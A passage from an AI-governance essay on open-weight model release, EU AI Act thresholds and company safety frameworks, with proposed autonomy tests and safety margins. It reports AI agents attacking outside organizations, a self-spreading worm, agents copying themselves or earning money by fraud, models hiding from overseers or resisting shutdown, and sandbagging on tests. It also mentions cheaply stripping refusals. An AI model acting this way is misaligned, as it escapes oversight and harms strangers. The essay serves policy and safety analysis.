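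GLM-5.3 came out after most of the releases he considered and is much better at hacking than those models were. If criminals used it to attack Chinese banks or hospitals, the government would have a domestic reason to restrict its successor. Z.ai's two-week delay also shows that a Chinese developer can stage a release when it considers a model dangerous, although Z.ai still published the model.

### What one country's rule can delay

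Suppose the US banned its own developers from publishing models above some level of ability. The public would still get such a model as soon as any developer elsewhere published one. If tⱼ is the date on which developer j would publish, the rule delays public access by:

```
(earliest tⱼ among developers outside the rule) − (earliest tⱼ among all developers)
```

Suppose a Chinese developer would publish in March, an American one in June and a European one the following January. An American rule alone would cause no delay, because the Chinese model would still come out in March. A Chinese rule alone would delay release by three months, until June. If both countries adopted the rule, the delay would be ten months. So the second country to join can add far more delay than the first, and a rule that looks useless on its own may be worth having as part of an agreement.

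The American rule could even be harmful if it didn't delay anything. US developers would lose customers to Chinese ones, and the public would lose the choice of an open model from a developer subject to American courts. The rule would matter more if American developers regained the lead in open models.

Chip controls and measures against distillation may delay when a foreign developer has a dangerous model to publish, though they don't forbid it to publish. If they delayed the Chinese model from March to May, the public would get it two months later, even without Beijing's agreement.

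An agreement would need China's participation, as Amodei acknowledges. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Governments could have a similar shared interest in stopping agents that copy themselves or steal computing power, since a worm spreads beyond the country where it was released. But each government would have to trust the other to test its models honestly, and each would be tempted to let its own companies publish first.

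A country acting alone can still regulate companies that rent out GLM-5.3 on its territory, wherever the model came from. It could require them to identify their customers, cap an agent's spending and respond to complaints. Because GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, such rules are more practical than they would be for a model that fits on a laptop. This advantage may be temporary, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from smaller models.

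## Release thresholds in the EU AI Act and company frameworks, and the place of autonomy in them

Amodei's proposal for safety tests before release does not specify which results would block a release. The European Union bases its threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, while leading developers base theirs on what a model can do. Few of these rules directly address whether a model could run for weeks as an agent without human help.

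### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. It adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Ansari notes that the law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as having systemic risk. When deciding whether to do so, the Commission may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, but the Act sets no threshold for either.

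OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the computing threshold. Training took 2.1 million processor-hours, and a processor of that kind might average 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The total would be about:

```
2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations
```

That is less than a third of the threshold, although the model can run as an agent.

Ansari objects that thresholds based on training compute leave out the computing used after training. In one example, an ability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries many answers. Running a model in a goal loop also adds computing after training.

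### Exemptions for open models and people who modify them

Under the Act, the developer of an open model doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model if the license lets anyone use, change and share it, and if the weights and basic technical information are public. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. All these developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The MIT license that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3 meets the license condition, but a license that banned commercial use would not.

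A model with systemic risk loses these exemptions. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft has little purpose once anyone can download the weights. The Act does not specifically forbid publishing the weights, so a developer may do so if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

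Someone who fine-tunes a model can also take on a developer's duties, but only for the modification. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply these duties when the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing that trained the original model, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the threshold. Anthropic spent $4,400 doing this to GLM-5.3. At $4 per processor-hour and the speed assumed above, that buys about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, roughly a two-thousandth of the threshold. As under SB 1047, the person who strips the safeguards would have none of the developer's duties. A deployer who runs the unmodified model in a goal loop wouldn't have them either.

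Other parts of the Act do apply to agents in use. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), interactive AI systems must now tell people they are dealing with AI. An online shop's agent could comply and still try to earn as much as possible.

### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers of systemic-risk models must assess, alongside weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code mentions self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes.

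The Code doesn't set a level of autonomy at which a developer must withhold a model. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and allows a safety margin for errors and later improvements. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who build on a model, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

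OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company applies the Code, has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide from its overseers. OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 include a model acquiring resources while people actively try to stop it.

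OpenAI calls this scheme exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement. The scheme also suits open-weight models poorly, because the two higher tiers combine competence with stealth. An agent needs stealth if its host is watching for signs of trouble, but not if a deployer runs it on her own machine and wants it to continue. A model could therefore be competent enough to run a fraudulent business for months and still not fit the description of Tier 2.

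### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If those fail, the office can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

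Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to September 1 and says they went to more than 30 recipients.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organizations because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that legal experts disagree about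 whether the Act covers these incidents.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. No fine or recall appears to have followed. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to check developers' claims for itself, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers report. Such checks would require staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the office's planned staffing looks inadequate, along with a recommendation of at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

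Both investigations concern companies that can change or switch off their own models. A recall could not reach private copies of an open-weight model, so the Commission has much more influence over such a model before publication than after it.

### Autonomy in companies' own frameworks

Most leading developers have a safety framework that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these frameworks commonly include conditions for halting development and plans to measure a model's full abilities. The frameworks differ in how they treat autonomy.

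OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Autonomous replication is only a topic for research. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources while committing illegal acts that cause severe harm. OpenAI also studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

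In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later it was still using the existing version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and would need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its approach more. In its first policy, from 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It replaced that policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies heavily on regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and lists the company's recommendations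 for the whole industry separately.

The policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic described this threshold in terms of doubling the rate of progress and has since revised it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also assesses the danger that misaligned models might act harmfully on their own. It covers harm from use both inside and outside the company.

The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run additional copies on rented hardware. By the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind had replaced this with thresholds for AI research and an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication in 2024 with a checkpoint that led to more testing. OpenAI split up its broader "model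 autonomy" category in 2025.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but not autonomy as a separate danger. Under the framework, Meta will not release a model that reaches the High risk level unless it can first reduce the risk. But the framework doesn't require Meta to publish its assessments, and Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a public assessment against it.

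In China, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published a joint framework in 2025 that treats loss of control as a major category of risk. It sorts models into three zones. Green allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. Shanghai AI Lab's accompanying tests included self-replication, for which most of the models tested were in the green zone and a few were in the yellow.

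| Framework | Autonomy or self-replication | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Self-improvement is a threshold; replication and long-range autonomy are under study | No explicit ban, but publication triggers new tests |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Faster AI research is a threshold; risk reports cover misaligned models | Anthropic keeps its weights private anyway |
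| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI research is a threshold; loss of human control is exploratory | No explicit ban, but higher levels call for stronger protection of weights |
| Meta, 2025 | Absent as a separate danger | Withholds models at High or above, for weapons and hacking only |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Self-replication is part of loss of control | Red zone suspends deployment |

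OpenAI's rules come close to banning the publication of models rated High, though they don't say so. To deploy a model rated High in weapons or hacking, the company must show that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Against malicious users, it might show that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitoring catches abuse, or that only trusted people have access. None of these arguments holds once the weights are published. Against a misaligned model, OpenAI might argue that the model has good values, follows instructions or works under close supervision. Anyone with the weights can remove all of that too. The only argument on OpenAI's list that still largely holds is that the model cannot cause severe harm on its own, and even that can fail as people improve the model.

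Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer has already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. But OpenAI must announce the change, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the other model's weights were public, OpenAI could probably keep stronger safeguards on a hosted model, but it could hardly do so after publishing its own model's weights.

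### Why weapons came first

OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities whose potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Biological weapons fit these conditions well because an attack could kill thousands of people, and testers can compare a model's answers with those of experts, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A money-earning agent fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm less well, because that definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that cheats people out of $500 a day takes $182,500 a year, so about 550,000 such agents would have to run for a year to cause $100 billion of losses. There could be that many only if agents copied themselves very widely or many people deployed them.

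The human baseline is also less informative for autonomy than for biological weapons. Few people can make a biological weapon, so a model that helps a novice make one has clearly added something, but almost any adult can open a bank account and rent a server. An autonomous agent matters because it could do these things thousands of times with nobody in charge, and comparing it with one skilled person doesn't measure that.

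OpenAI kept replication off its list of thresholds because its account of how the harm would happen was "not yet sufficiently mature". That was reasonable in early 2025, when models failed RepliBench's identity check and struggled to keep copies running. It looks weaker after the Toronto worm and Anthropic's copying experiments. OpenAI would probably count such worms under hacking, because its definition of replication excludes cases that depend on abilities for which it already has thresholds. An agent that rents its servers and sends false invoices is more likely to fit neither category.

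### What an autonomy threshold could measure

A threshold for agents would have to be based on several abilities. RepliBench could supply some of the tests, though current models would need harder versions.

| Ability | What testers could record | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Working unaided | How long a task would take a person, at a stated success rate | Most existing tests use software tasks |
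| Obtaining money and computing | Earnings divided by running costs over 30 days | Real trials can harm strangers, and simulated customers may be too easy |
| Persistence | Days until the agent needs human help | A 90-day test takes 90 days, about as long as Moonshot took to replace Kimi K3 |
| Recovery after shutdown | Whether it is running again within a day of losing a server or account | Testers must be certain that it cannot escape |

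The success rate matters a great deal for the first measure. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person h hours, and is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then:

```
2^(−t/h)
```

A model with an h of 16 hours, the task length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time, would complete only about 18 percent of 40-hour tasks and would reach 95 percent reliability only on tasks of about 70 minutes. A regulator might use the 50 percent figure for an agent that can make repeated attempts, but the 95 percent figure is more relevant for an agent that would lose its only account after one mistake.

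The regulator must also decide how to combine the measures. An agent with no sponsor needs all of these abilities, but a deployer can help an agent past some of the steps, so a model that fails one test may still be unsafe to publish. It would be safer to test an open-weight model with a human helper. Testers should also remove the model's refusals beforehand and give it an uncapped goal.

### Why publication needs a safety margin

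A test measures what a model can do with the scaffolds and training available at the time. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use it. A developer that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so before release it has to allow for improvements that other people will make.

As an illustration, suppose regulators decide that nobody should publish a model that can complete 40-hour tasks half the time. Suppose also that better scaffolds will later double the length of task a model can complete, and that fine-tuning will double it again. Together they multiply the length by four, so the developer can publish only if:

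```
measured length × 4 < 40 hours
```

The model's measured time horizon must therefore be below 10 hours at release. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the right multiplier. GPT-5, which METR measured at 2 hours and 17 minutes in 2025, would have passed, while Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, would have failed.

A hosted model needs a smaller margin than an open-weight one because its host can withdraw it, whereas released weights can't be recalled. If the fourfold improvement takes two years at a steady rate, the length grows by a factor of about 1.4 every six months. A host that tests its model every six months could start at up to 28 hours (40 ÷ 1.4), rather than 10, and withdraw the model when it came too close to the limit.

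Errors in the test require a further margin. If a model is measured at 8 hours but the true figure could be from 5 to 13, a cautious regulator would use 13 and refuse publication. Some models may also deliberately do badly when they recognize a test. OpenAI studies this as "sandbagging" and suggests either finding a test method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability.

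The margin only has to cover improvements made before much better models are publicly available, because after that a deployer has little reason to keep improving an old one. As with marginal risk, though, the total risk may still have grown.

### Would this ban every useful agent?

Developers and customers could object that a 10-hour limit would keep nearly every useful agent model closed. People want open models that can work independently for days, for example to repair a large program or manage a shop's orders. A limit on weapons knowledge doesn't affect most users, but a 10-hour limit would remove the main ability they want. It would also apply equally to bounded and maximizing agents, since the deployer sets the goal after release.

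That objection is largely right about a permanent limit based on task length alone. Customers could still use such models through a host, so the agents would not disappear, but hospitals and startups that need their own copy would have to use a weaker model. The limit would be easier to defend if it applied only when there was also evidence that the model could support itself or recover from shutdown. Even then, it would probably restrict some useful models, because a model good enough to run an honest business could probably also pay for its own servers.

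One reply is to release the model in stages. A developer could first host it with monitoring, then give the weights to selected organizations, and publish them only if the earlier stages went well. Özcan and colleagues favor such a tiered system, in which a model becomes more open as evidence of its safety accumulates. The middle stage would let hospitals and researchers run the model privately, but each additional organization that holds the weights could leak them. If 100 organizations each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

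Another option is to delay publishing a model's weights until defenses catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which people can use advanced AI to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. Email and payment companies could use this time to close loopholes open to agents that earn money, such as the use of an invoicing service to get around email limits in the Bottleneck Labs trial.

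A delay might set open developers back less than they fear, because their models already trail hosted ones. Suppose the rule allowed publication six months after the first hosted model of equal ability. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind in hacking, so Z.ai would have had to wait about two more months. Under Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, Z.ai could have published immediately. Nobody appears to have measured the gap for autonomy in the same way.

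Hosted developers can also delay releases, but this doesn't necessarily lengthen the window. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. If hosted developers pause for three months while open developers continue, a five-month lead shrinks to two. An open developer might then be first to release a model of a given ability, and a six-month clock that starts with a hosted release would never begin.

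The rule would therefore need another starting point, such as the date a developer reports its test results to a regulator, and it would need to specify what happens when the time is up. With a fixed date, companies might do nothing to prepare and still face the agents six months later. If publication had to wait until defenses were ready, it might never happen, especially if the companies responsible for preparing wanted to keep open competitors out. A regulator could set a date and allow one extension if tests showed that agents could still easily abuse important services.
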